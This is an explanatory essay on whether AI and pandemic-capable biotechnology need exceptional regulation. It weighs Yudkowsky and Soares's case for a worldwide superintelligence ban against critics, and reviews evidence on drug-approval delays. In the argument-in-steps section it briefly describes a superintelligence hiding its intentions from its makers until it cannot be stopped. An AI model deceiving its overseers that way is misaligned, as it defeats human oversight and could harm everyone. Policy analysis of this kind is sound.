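# Should AI and Biotechnology Be Regulated Differently from Other Technologies? Yudkowsky's View and Its Critics

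## What does it mean to say that a technology needs exceptional regulation?

In most countries, a company can sell most new products without first getting government approval. But a drug maker must satisfy a regulator before it sells a medicine, and a private firm may not enrich uranium without government oversight. People who work on technology policy disagree about whether artificial intelligence and the parts of biotechnology that could start a global pandemic should also be treated as exceptions.

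Some people who want exceptional regulation for AI would like far fewer technologies to be subject to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they argue that American drug regulation kills far more people than it saves, that zoning makes housing too expensive, and that onerous rules essentially destroyed the country's nuclear power industry. On the same page, they ask governments to stop research on more capable AI.

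They want that stop to be worldwide and to apply to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental tasks. MIRI's report with a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), defines it slightly differently, as AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Wanting fewer rules for reactors but a ban on superintelligence is consistent only if something sets superintelligence apart from drugs, houses and reactors.

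### Permission and precaution

Light-touch regulation means letting people make and sell products without prior permission, and dealing with harm through courts, existing law and narrow rules. The principle behind it is called permissionless innovation. Geoffrey Manne, in *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no contracts required"* (2014), credits the phrase to Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the Internet. The principle's best-known advocate is the policy analyst Adam Thierer.

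In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Thierer argued that governments should allow experiments with new technology unless opponents make a compelling case that an experiment will cause serious harm. Society can deal with lesser problems if they arise, he argued, through education, social pressure, self-regulation and above all the common law, meaning the rules on negligence, contract and property that judges develop case by case. His main example is the Internet, which the American authorities closed to commercial use until 1989. The benefits that the ban had held back became visible only after they lifted it.

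The rival idea is the precautionary principle, which holds that a serious possible harm can justify restriction before anyone has proved it. Versions of the principle differ in how much they demand. In Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments agreed that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one reason for delay but leaves most other questions open. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), drafted at a conference in Wisconsin, goes much further, calling for precaution in all human endeavours and putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Thierer describes the principle as stricter still, requiring developers to prove that an invention will cause no harm to individuals, groups or even cultural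 norms.

Few defenders of precaution would accept that last version, and Thierer later granted, in the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), that the principle is not always as rigid as its critics suggest. A better objection, which he also reports, is that the principle gives officials no guidance on when to act or how to weigh what society loses by acting. Rio's term "cost-effective" only begins to address the second problem. The OECD's survey of the dispute cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's worry that precautionary measures can be paralysing.

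Thierer compares the choice for AI to a traffic light. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), he wrote that most real policies are hybrids, and that what matters is whether the law starts out nearer to red or to green.

In practice, the choice is often between prior approval and liability after the fact. Under prior approval, nobody may make or sell a product until a regulator has judged it acceptable. Under liability, anyone may make or sell it, but people it injures can sue. American drug law began without prior approval. Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906, after a trade in quack remedies that contained alcohol, opiates or chloroform. According to The Roots of Progress' *Who regulates the regulators?*, the act gave officials no power to review a drug before it went on sale, and the power to approve drugs in advance came later.

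Liability works well when money can repair the harm, but often it can't, even in ordinary accidents. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* gives the example of someone who loses parts of both legs through another person's negligence. Damages will buy artificial limbs, but they will not restore the victim's earlier condition. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, could not be repaired with money at all. Extinction would leave no claimant and no court, so the prospect of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from risking it.

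Who bears the risk also matters, because a product can harm people who neither bought it nor agreed to the danger. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) matches the level of regulation to how far the harm reaches. He would let informed customers decide for themselves, let cities and countries set rules about cigarette smoke, and use treaties for products that kill people on the other side of the planet.

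Some biological research could do harm at that distance. Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts or organisms, sometimes using DNA that a laboratory orders from a supplier. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, but in this debate the phrase refers to experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. Much work in both fields involves no dangerous pathogen, so "biotechnology" is too broad a name for what worries people. Yudkowsky and Soares would like biochemists to do more experiments, but "not on deadly viruses".

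### Three claims in one word

Exceptionalism about a technology is the view that it needs stricter rules than technologies generally do, or different ones. An exceptionalist may be making a claim about the harm, the tool, or the form of the law. These claims need different evidence, but arguments about AI often conflate them.

The claim about harm is that the worst this technology could do differs in kind from the damage other technologies do. Harm to third parties is not enough to establish this. In *Are you anti-technology?*, Yudkowsky and Soares even defend the coal smoke that gave Londoners lung cancer, because industrialisation raised everyone's living standards. London survived, and its people could later decide to burn less coal, but Yudkowsky and Soares cannot accept a gamble with the whole species.

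The claim about the tool is that courts and narrow rules will not do, and that the technology calls for prior approval or a ban. MIRI's draft treaty contains both. Its thresholds, as set out in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), depend on how many arithmetic operations go into training a model:

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Above 10²² operations | Developers report the run, American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and an international body monitors it |
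| Above 10²³ operations, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ operations, for any training | Prohibited |

By 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, starting years earlier with GPT-4. The treaty's ceiling is a tenth of that level, so it would stop new models of a familiar size as well as superintelligence, its stated target. *Article I* of a version on the book's website justifies this on the grounds that nobody knows at what point further progress would produce superintelligence, so states must also refrain from activities that materially advance towards it.

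The treaty would also require owners to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, roughly $500,000 worth in 2025, into monitored facilities. States would restrict research into more efficient AI chips and into ways of training general-purpose systems far more cheaply. As a last resort, the treaty would authorise limited military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. MIRI would leave most household computing alone and permit narrow AI applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation.

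The claim about the form of the law is that the technology needs its own legal regime because general law is inadequate. Legal scholars usually mean this by "AI exceptionalism". In *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (2026), Maarten Herbosch describes it as a conviction that certain technologies require a systematic legal overhaul, and he thinks it dominates AI regulation, often without rigorous justification. He draws on the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who in 1996 compared the new subject of cyberlaw to a "law of the horse". Easterbrook argued that the ordinary law of contract and negligence already covers people who sell horses or get kicked by them, and that a special course on horses would only hide the principles that matter.

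Herbosch, who teaches law at KU Leuven, sees two main drawbacks in starting afresh. If lawyers treat a machine as outside the law's reach, the people who built and used it can escape responsibility. Existing law also contains compromises between competing values, which a new statute may undo without anyone noticing. He adds that writers on AI law sometimes attribute to present systems properties that only some future system would have, and then conclude that the old rules have failed. He sees a use for a milder exceptionalism, in which legislators patch the gaps that a new technology exposes in existing law. His own proposal takes this approach, adding narrow duties of documentation and accountability to the law already in force.

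This is a strong criticism of broad AI statutes such as the European Union's AI Act, one of Herbosch's two main targets. The other is the opposite policy, a ten-year bar on states enforcing laws that restrict AI, which the US House of Representatives passed in May 2025 and the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. That proposal also singled AI out, but for gentler treatment than other products get. The criticism has less force against the draft treaty, whose drafters openly legislate for a system nobody has built. No obvious change to liability law would help if the injured parties were all dead.

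One can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who co-wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years and calls the use of AI in bioweapons research a real threat. Yet he is a prominent sceptic of AI regulation, as Robert Wiblin explains in introducing an interview with him, because he fears that adopting the wrong rules too early would lock society into a brittle political and economic order. He therefore takes much of the claim about harm seriously but resists the claim about the tool. Conversely, every American state requires a licensing exam for hairdressers, though nobody thinks hairdressing threatens civilisation.

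### Four positions

Brian Williamson, a telecoms and technology consultant who writes for CEPA, a Washington think tank, favors light rules for all technologies. He argues that regulators left steam and electricity alone and dealt with particular uses, such as railways. If AI makes mass surveillance cheap, he thinks the answer may be a surveillance law that applies whether or not the people doing the surveillance use AI.

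Yudkowsky and Soares favor light regulation, with exceptions for AI and dangerous biology. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* they agree that the bar for state intervention should not be low, but argue that superintelligence clears any reasonable bar. They cite the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent.

Others want caution towards all new technology, in the spirit of Wingspread. James Hughes's *Global Technology Regulation* recounts that one such group, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until investigators had settled every safety issue. Supporters of this view can cite the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a second volume of case studies on chemicals and other innovations where neglecting or misusing precaution proved damaging and costly.

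The last position, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for in 2025, is that AI is a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the Internet. Unlike people who want light rules for every technology, those who hold this position expect AI to need real regulation, like the rules that eventually brought order to American meatpacking and coal mining. Derek Thompson (2026) gives both examples in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

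Thompson thinks the most urgent arguments about AI policy are really arguments about whether AI is normal. That describes the dispute between Yudkowsky and Narayanan better than it describes the position of Ball, who expects AI to be very abnormal and still wants governments to hold back.

The difference between light rules for everything and light rules with exceptions is also smaller than it sounds. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Precautionary Principle* (2022), even Thierer allows an "anti-catastrophe principle", a limited precaution for threats that are tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Extinction is irreversible and catastrophic by definition, so the two sides disagree over whether the threat is tangible and immediate. Thierer wants to see the threat before he restricts anything, while Yudkowsky expects that it will be too late to forbid a superintelligence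 by the time anyone can see one.

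## What does Yudkowsky say about overregulation, and why does he exempt superintelligence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and decision theory who co-founded MIRI in 2000. He also started LessWrong, a community blog on human reasoning whose members were arguing about the dangers of AI long before chatbots.

Yudkowsky's dislike of regulation is older than his fear of AI. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), an autobiographical essay, he recalls his father saying that if today's kind of government had existed a hundred years earlier, it would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle argued against the predictions of resource exhaustion and famine made in the 1960s and 1970s. He came to see history as a fight between scientists and engineers, who had raised the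 standard of living, and opponents who had resisted smallpox vaccination, anaesthetics in childbirth and the steam engine. He especially despised people who claimed the middle ground and said that technology helps humanity only under proper regulation, and he asked whether humanity would have done better with committees to oversee the use of fire.

When he wrote the essay, Yudkowsky thought his younger self had missed something big, but he did not take back the complaint. People see the victims when a regulator approves a bad drug, but not the patients who die while a good drug waits for approval. He cited an estimate that in America at least four patients die waiting for every person the delay saves.

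He and Soares still held this view in 2025, when they wrote in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity regulates technology "far too much, in many cases". In *Are you anti-technology?* they champion nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), technology to make people more intelligent, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. They expect some of these positions to be unpopular with their readers.

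Yudkowsky and Soares also use their complaint about overregulation to support a ban. People often tell them that nobody can stop a technology, and they reply that governments do it all the time. If American officials could all but destroy a nuclear power industry, which Yudkowsky and Soares regret, then governments can stop a technology. They think it would be "truly tragic and absurd" to use that power on medicine, housing and energy but not on a technology that would kill everyone. The nuclear example doesn't show that a technology can be stopped worldwide, because American rules held back American reactors while France went on building its own. Yudkowsky himself insists that a halt to AI would have to hold everywhere.

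### From nanotechnology to a treaty

Yudkowsky first saw a risk to everyone in 1997 or 1998, while arguing about molecular nanotechnology, which would use machines to build things atom by atom. Other enthusiasts said people could easily defend themselves against hostile machines of this kind, for example with walls of a diamond-like material. He answered that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, that attackers had held the advantage since 1945, and that nobody could even secure a computer network, where the defenders control every one and zero. By the end of the argument, he realized that the survival of all intelligent life from Earth was at stake. Until then, he writes in *Raised in Technophilia*, he had assumed that technology could kill individuals but never destroy the future as a whole.

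Yudkowsky once believed that nanotechnology could kill everyone. Instead of asking for regulation, he decided to go "full steam ahead on AI" in order to have it before nanotechnology arrived. He had been planning to do this anyway, and he later came to regard it as a mistake. To support a ban, he needed to believe that restriction could work, as well as that the technology put everyone at risk.

In September 2021, Yudkowsky still doubted that stirring up public fear of AI would help. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of an online chat about artificial general intelligence (AGI) with mostly anonymous guests, one guest asked whether it was hopeless to use such fear to make every AI project harder. Yudkowsky asked what a delay of three months or two years would achieve if everybody died at the end of it. He expected the fear to push the work towards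 a government project, which he called "much more hopeless" than DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Officials might conclude that their own country had to build AGI first. He said he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in computing, but "Earth was never going to go down that route."

As a counterexample, the guests told Yudkowsky that public hostility had slowed human genetic engineering by far more than three months. He replied that it had also ruled out the good uses and driven the science into other countries. Libertarians now raise much the same objections to his treaty.

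Yudkowsky proposed the ban in *TIME* magazine in 2023, and said countries should be willing to enforce it by destroying a rogue data centre by airstrike. In 2021 he saw no way to hold back the next competitor for more than a couple of years. A worldwide treaty is meant to solve this by binding every competitor. He has also become less pessimistic about politicians. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he describes telling the backers of a proposed national ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added a provision against exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. He concludes that politicians are "a lot more sensible, in some real-life cases" than libertarian writing had led him to believe. His evidence here is one anecdote about a proposal, and he says only that his words plausibly had some effect.

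He now asks for the halt set out in MIRI's draft treaty, which would let owners use the chips for large AI systems only in supervised data centres. People could keep today's chatbots, and he and Soares would allow medical AI if it had adequate oversight and was not general enough to be dangerous.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that this relies on force. The essay opens with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that the state collects all taxes at gunpoint, which taught Yudkowsky as a child that government rests on violence. He still thinks so, and still counts himself among the "old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians", after the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein. But he now thinks it matters that people in a well-run state can learn the rules and avoid the force, though he expects his fellow libertarians to roll their eyes at the point. Someone who pays their taxes knows that they will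 not get shot. For nearly everyone, a law against smuggling chips and building a secret data centre would add very little to the list of things they must not do.

One reader objected in a comment on the essay that states are not always the predictable party. The reader pointed out that the English Parliament was defending norms the Crown had broken when it fought Charles I, and that modern prosecutors have wide discretion over whom to charge. This is a fair point about actual governments. Yudkowsky had limited his claim to a "high-functioning ideal state", but the states that would have to enforce the treaty include several he would presumably not describe that way.

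### The argument in steps

Put in order, the case that Yudkowsky and Soares made in 2025 and 2026 runs roughly like this:

1. People who understand a danger may accept it for themselves, and by default the state should leave them and the seller alone. (Value)
2. When a product endangers other people, the decision belongs at the level that the harm reaches: a city or country for harm nearby, and nations acting together for harm across the planet. (Value)
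3. Gambling with the whole human species is far worse than gambling with some people's lives, and nobody may do it when the odds are bad. (Value)
4. A superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, wherever its developers built it. (Fact)
5. There would be no second try. (Fact)
6. Only a halt that applies everywhere would prevent this, and states could enforce one at a tolerable cost. (Fact)

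Therefore states should agree to stop the development of superintelligence, and enforce the agreement.

In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares gives the usual reason for expecting disaster, which is that developers grow modern AI systems rather than craft them and so cannot predict or control them well. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky explains that people write a fairly small program, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, and the resulting system does things that nobody chose. Engineers ordinarily find such faults by watching designs fail. Yudkowsky thinks they could not do so with superintelligence, because a system much smarter than its makers might hide its intentions until they could no longer stop it.

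Yudkowsky argues that only a universal halt would work. In his view, shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the victims, because everyone would still die, slightly later. If the head of a laboratory tried to close it, the owners would appoint someone else, and if AI development remained legal only in Iceland, work there would be enough to kill everyone. These arguments support the view that partial measures fail, but they do not show that a universal halt would succeed. For that, he relies mostly on the history of nuclear weapons.

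Someone can accept all three value premises and still reject the ban. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expect AI to be a normal technology, so they can agree that gambling with humanity is unacceptable while denying that anyone is about to do it.

### Coal, carbon and warheads

Yudkowsky and Soares applaud the industrialisation that produced London's coal smoke, even though the Londoners who got lung cancer had not agreed to breathe it. In their view, then, harm to people who never consented is not enough to justify a ban. This makes it hard to read their argument as resting mainly on consent.

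The rule about levels of government does not settle the matter either. It makes coal smoke London's business, but it only identifies who should decide, and London could have decided either way. The same is true at the top level. A treaty can impose a tax or a safety standard as easily as a prohibition, so even if superintelligence is a subject for treaties, it takes further premises to show that the treaty should forbid it. (Yudkowsky also defends regional rules on the grounds that people can choose where to live. A Victorian labourer might have disputed that.)

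In *Are you anti-technology?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference by "scope", since gambling with the entire species differs from gambling with the lives of customers or bystanders. But scope cannot be the whole answer. If it were, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would be enough for a ban, and with some effort one can imagine almost any powerful technology causing human extinction, including several that Yudkowsky and Soares want more of.

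The odds have to matter, because without them the principle would forbid nearly everything and lead to the same precautionary politics that Yudkowsky learned to despise at nine. He and his co-author understate this, adding almost as an afterthought that the gamble is worse, "doubly so," when the field is immature and the odds of winning are awful. Neither *Are you anti-technology?* nor *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* gives a level of risk below which the gamble would become acceptable. This hardly matters for Yudkowsky, who thinks that present methods lead to death more or less by default. But someone who puts the risk at 1% cannot tell from the principle as he states it what to support.

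Industrialisation also differs from superintelligence in that it left survivors to enjoy its gains, which can be weighed against the deaths. If a superintelligence kills everyone, nobody is left to enjoy what it could have done, and Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the appeal to AI's great benefits for that reason. Overall, their argument depends mainly on a high probability of a total loss from which nobody recovers, and much less on consent than a first reading suggests.

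Climate change also tests the principle. London's chimneys gave off smoke, which the principle leaves to Londoners, but they also gave off carbon dioxide, which warms the whole planet and so becomes a matter for international negotiation. Yudkowsky does not draw this conclusion, but he does explain why the remedy for coal can be milder. He writes that stopping one coal-fired power station makes the world a little less warm a century later. Because results are roughly proportional to effort, a climate treaty can do some good with quotas or prices, even if some countries don't join. His principle therefore covers climate change without justifying a ban. It would still commit him to saying that nineteenth-century industrialisation was partly the whole world's business, which fits a little uneasily with the applause for it.

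Nuclear weapons are a closer match, and Yudkowsky uses them as his main precedent. After 1945, he writes, people feared that if every country acquired the bomb, someone would eventually use it, and some thought only a world dictatorship could prevent this. Instead, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of the weapons despite hating each other, and proliferation was much slower than the pessimists had forecast.

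But those governments kept their own arsenals, whereas under the AI treaty nobody would have a superintelligence. If harm on a planetary scale calls for a ban, why not ban warheads too? The best answer available to Yudkowsky is that a warhead does nothing until someone launches it, and a government that fears retaliation may never do so, but he expects a superintelligence to act on its own. He also openly ranks superintelligence as the greater danger. If North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear bombs, built an unmonitored data centre from stolen chips and refused to close it, he would have the treaty's members destroy it with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear strike, but he would accept the risk.

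### What he says about biology

In these writings, Yudkowsky mostly wants to speed up biotechnology. He supports challenge trials and research on making people more intelligent, and in 2021 he regretted that the public would not allow "good" forms of human genetic engineering. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares suggest that a society worried about losing progress to an AI halt could speed up nuclear power and biochemistry instead. His one restriction, made there in an aside, is that the extra experiments should not be on deadly viruses.

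In the aside, they exclude deadly viruses from the work they would encourage, but they do not call for a ban on studying them, a treaty, or even an end to public funding. Yudkowsky's rule about distance would make engineered pandemics a subject for international agreement, since they would kill people on the other side of the planet from the laboratory. That inference is reasonable, but he does not draw it in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, where the product that kills people across the planet is superintelligence. The slogan "deregulate everything except AI and pandemic pathogens" is closer to his principles than to anything he wrote there.

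Other people do link AI with gain-of-function research. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* concedes that no Republican likes to lead the way on more regulation. But it cites President Trump's order against funding gain-of-function research as a case where intervention was right, and argues that AI now warrants a more serious response too. The forum post *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* considers whether campaigners could learn how to ban dangerous AI by first getting the world to ban gain-of-function research. Its author vaguely remembered that leading biosecurity people were not very keen, because they saw easier ways to make progress.

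### Libertarians on both sides

A libertarian can reach Yudkowsky's conclusion without coming to trust the state. Many libertarians oppose regulation because it tends to slow things down, whatever officials intend. If a technology is about to kill everyone, that slowing effect is a reason to regulate it.

Two libertarians with an equally low opinion of government can disagree about banning superintelligence because they disagree about how dangerous it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity has a 5% chance of surviving superintelligence without a ban. Suppose also that governments botch a ban nine times out of ten, and that a botched ban halves the chance of survival, while a successful one raises it to 60%. A ban then raises the overall chance from 5% to about 8% (0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 60%). But if the chance without a ban is 90%, and a successful ban would raise it to 95%, a ban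 by the same governments lowers the overall chance to 50%.

Dean Ball is relatively optimistic about AI. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he calls himself a libertarian in most of the ways that matter for policy and describes the state as "a kind of tragic necessity". He opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", with one exception, and is against pauses and bans. He also doubts that AI will kill everyone, so one would expect his exception to be milder than Yudkowsky's. He told Wiblin that government in a democracy is meant to respond to impulses the public feels first. That approach is sensible only if there will be a second try, and Yudkowsky thinks there won't be.

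People who worry about AI do not always support strong measures. In *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott describes moderating a conversation between the AI entrepreneur Oren Etzioni and the physicist Max Tegmark, who is far more alarmed than Etzioni. Both men thought governments should regulate AI. Schlott told them she shared the public's concern but distrusted the sudden populist passion behind it. Etzioni said he was terrified of what democracies do when fear leads them to regulate something they don't understand.

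The libertarian magazine *Reason* rejects a halt altogether. *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us or Kill Innocent People* (2026) argues against Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on new American data centres. It recalls a nineteenth-century cartoon of a telegraph lineman's body smouldering in a tangle of electric wires, and gives thanks that nobody imposed a moratorium on electricity in 1889. Yudkowsky could agree, since electricity killed linemen but could not have killed everyone. He could even accept part of the magazine's other argument, that a moratorium would give America's rivals a dangerous advantage, because he also thinks a purely national ban would fail. They disagree mainly over *Reason*'s alternative, which is to train AI systems to respect liberty, because Yudkowsky does not believe that anyone knows how to make a superintelligence respect anything.

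The technology newsletter Stratechery took a different view in September 2026. It found the idea of a global regulatory regime on intelligence so off-putting that it preferred to "roll the dice", and added: "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well." The software developer Manton Reece (2026) quoted the passage on his blog but was not sure that he agreed with it.

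Evidence about AI can't answer someone who prefers liberty to survival, because the disagreement is about values. Yudkowsky would let such people risk their own lives for liberty, as he would let them freeze their bodies or volunteer to be infected. But consent matters here because superintelligence would also risk the lives of billions of others who may prefer to live.

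## How good is the evidence that most technology is overregulated?

Economists have been testing parts of Yudkowsky's complaint about regulation since the 1970s. Most of their evidence comes from the United States and concerns medicines and nuclear reactors. Critics of regulation in both fields give similar explanations for its failures, based on what happens to an official who makes a mistake.

### Blame and caution

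As Yudkowsky complained, people see the victims of a bad approval but not those of a delay. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* describes how this gives officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who value their careers a reason to wait. If a newly approved drug kills a child, reporters interview the parents, and the officials responsible may have to explain themselves to Congress. If a child dies while a drug that would have helped is still under review, the parents probably never hear of the drug. People also tend to discover bad approvals, because patients fall ill and complain, while a bad delay can go unnoticed for years.

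Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, led the agency's review of the first genetically engineered human insulin. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, telling Miller to "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly" if anything went wrong. Econlib, an economics website, reports a similar complaint from Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the agency, who said Congress had held so many hearings to criticise approvals that the agency had lost count.

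The FDA is sometimes criticised for withholding drugs, and it took some criticism when AIDS patients organised. But most people who would benefit from an unapproved drug don't know they would, so they can't organise. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Scott Alexander on the FDA*, the blogger Scott Alexander doesn't blame the officials for this, or even the politicians who set their mandate. He compares their position to that of a politician who would be blamed for the next bomb after relaxing the war on terror.

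In a recent example, the FDA's top vaccine regulator told colleagues in an internal email that covid vaccines had contributed to the deaths of at least 10 children, and cited this when setting out a stricter approach to approving vaccines. *The FDA kills far more people than vaccines do*, a forum post, objects that counting the deaths a vaccine causes is useless without a comparison to the deaths it prevents.

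Rules also pile up. The Roots of Progress calls this a ratchet. Officials add a rule after each disaster, and nobody wants to remove it later, because that would look like not caring about safety. Its clearest example is the ethics boards that review medical research. These worked tolerably well for almost 25 years. Then, between the late 1990s and 2001, federal officials suspended research at a dozen or so leading centres, often for trivial infractions. They also suspended it at Johns Hopkins, where a volunteer had died in an asthma study. Universities then hired administrators to prevent further suspensions. In one later study, a board wanted people having a heart attack to read and agree to a four-page form.

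Large firms can bear regulation more easily than new ones, because much of the cost of complying is the same whatever the size of the firm, and they may even gain from it. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Dickinson argues that established technology companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, because a few firms collect the benefits of a badly designed rule while its costs are spread across everybody else. This complicates the argument about blame, because a regulator under an industry's influence may be too hard on newcomers and too easy on the products the industry already sells. These incentives are a good reason to expect mistakes, but they aren't enough to establish how large the mistakes are, or even that they are always on the side of caution.

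### Thierer's general case

Thierer turns such complaints into a rule for all technology: anyone who wants a restriction should have to justify it with a formal cost-benefit analysis. He argues that people find out what an invention is good for mainly by using it, and that they learn to live with it by making mistakes and inventing new habits and repairs. In his view, a law written around the worst case prevents this learning along with the mistakes, so the best case never arrives. He quotes Congressman Jim Cooper's remark that "the future has no lobbyists". His examples include taxi commissions that tried to keep out Uber and Lyft, and the FDA's 2013 order that 23andMe stop marketing health information with its $99 genetic test.

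Cass Sunstein is not a libertarian, but one of his arguments supports part of this. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle is paralyzing because it forbids every option. Refusing a drug, for instance, leaves patients with their disease, so a principle that forbids creating any risk also forbids refusing the drug.

Thierer's argument works best when harm appears quickly and people can tell what caused it. He makes an exception for potentially catastrophic things such as uranium and bazookas, but he thinks precaution generally makes no sense when the harm is distant or its timing is unclear. By that standard, a poison that takes thirty years to act would not justify precaution. Yet trial and error works worst in such cases, because millions of people may have taken the poison before anyone learns that it is harmful.

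His taxi example shows that incumbents use rules to keep out competitors, but it is little evidence about products that can kill people. He concludes that the benefits of innovation almost always outweigh its harms. Judging that requires counting both the deaths innovation causes and the deaths it prevents. Researchers have come closest to doing this for drugs.

### What drug delays cost

The figures that Yudkowsky cited in *Raised in Technophilia* originated in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985) by Dale Gieringer, a policy consultant at Stanford. Gieringer examined the fall in American death rates from diseases such as high blood pressure, stroke and pneumonia between 1950 and 1977. With the help of medical experts, he estimated that new drugs accounted for a drop of 50 to 102 deaths a year per 100,000 people. He then assumed that a delay in approving drugs postpones all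 of their benefits by the same length of time.

To estimate the harm the FDA's caution had prevented, he listed the world's major drug accidents from 1950 to 1980. Most had happened in countries with looser rules, so he asked how many more casualties the United States would have had if its casualty rate had matched that of other developed countries.

| | Gieringer's estimate, per decade |
|---|---|
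| Deaths from an 8-month delay | 21,000–51,000 |
| Deaths from a 19-month delay | 51,000–120,000 |
| Casualties that stricter American rules prevented | about 5,000, or 10,000 at worst |

All of these figures are per decade. Yudkowsky gave them per year, which makes both the harm and the benefit ten times too large. The per-decade figures fit the arithmetic. An improvement of 50 to 102 deaths per 100,000 over 27 years is roughly 2 to 4 per 100,000 each year. If every drug arrives a year late, the death rate stays where it would have been a year earlier. In a country of about 200 million, that means some 3,700 to 7,600 extra deaths a year, or 37,000 to 76,000 a decade, which are the numbers Gieringer gives for a one-year delay. Yudkowsky's ratio of at least four deaths for every casualty avoided still holds, because he made the same error in both figures, but it falls to about two if Gieringer's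 lowest estimate of the harm is compared with his worst-case figure for casualties avoided.

Gieringer acknowledges that his estimate is rough. Drugs for high blood pressure were little used for years after approval, until a public education campaign promoted them, so approving them earlier might not have saved many people. Most of the lives in his table also came from drugs approved before 1962, when delays were short. He was therefore projecting how many lives would be lost to delay if progress continued at the old rate, rather than counting patients who had died waiting. On the other hand, he left out crippling strokes and other nonfatal illness, as well as drugs that companies never developed because approval cost too much.

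Gieringer also uses two different baselines. He measures the harm of delay against having no review period, but he measures the benefit of strict rules against foreign countries that had their own review periods. A government study had found that four out of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster than the United States did. Using that gap instead of the whole delay gives a similar range, so the mismatch matters less than it might.

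Gieringer's best example is timolol, a heart drug of the type called beta blockers. The FDA approved it for preventing second heart attacks in November 1981, seven months after a study showed that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. Gieringer estimates that the seven-month delay caused 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. He also suggests a figure of 45,000 to 70,000 deaths, counting from 1974, when the first clinical evidence appeared. That figure is much weaker, because early evidence often turns out to be wrong and doctors could already legally prescribe a similar drug, propranolol, for the same purpose, although few liked to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses.

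Later economists had a better test because the FDA began charging drug companies fees in the 1990s and used the money to review drugs faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that the quicker access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also set an extreme upper limit on the harm, about 56,000 years of life, by looking at drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons. Even at that limit, the gain was at least three times the loss. NBER's summary of the study, *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, cautions that it combines all classes of drug and covers only drugs submitted by September 2002. The study is still stronger evidence than Gieringer's because it examines a change that actually took place.

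### Thalidomide and the case for approval

Defenders of the FDA usually start with thalidomide, a tranquilliser that many women took during pregnancy. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide but in only 17 in the United States, where the FDA had put off approving it. Gieringer estimates that approval would have led to another 10,000 to 19,000 American casualties.

He thinks the country was mostly lucky. Of 22 later experiments on animals, 13 failed to show the effect, so more laboratory tests before approval might well have found nothing. *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays*, from the free-market advocacy group CEI, points out that Sweden and Canada also had approval systems and let the drug through. A delay saved American babies by giving news time to arrive from Europe. A country that waits can learn from the injuries in countries that don't, but this stops working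 if every country waits.

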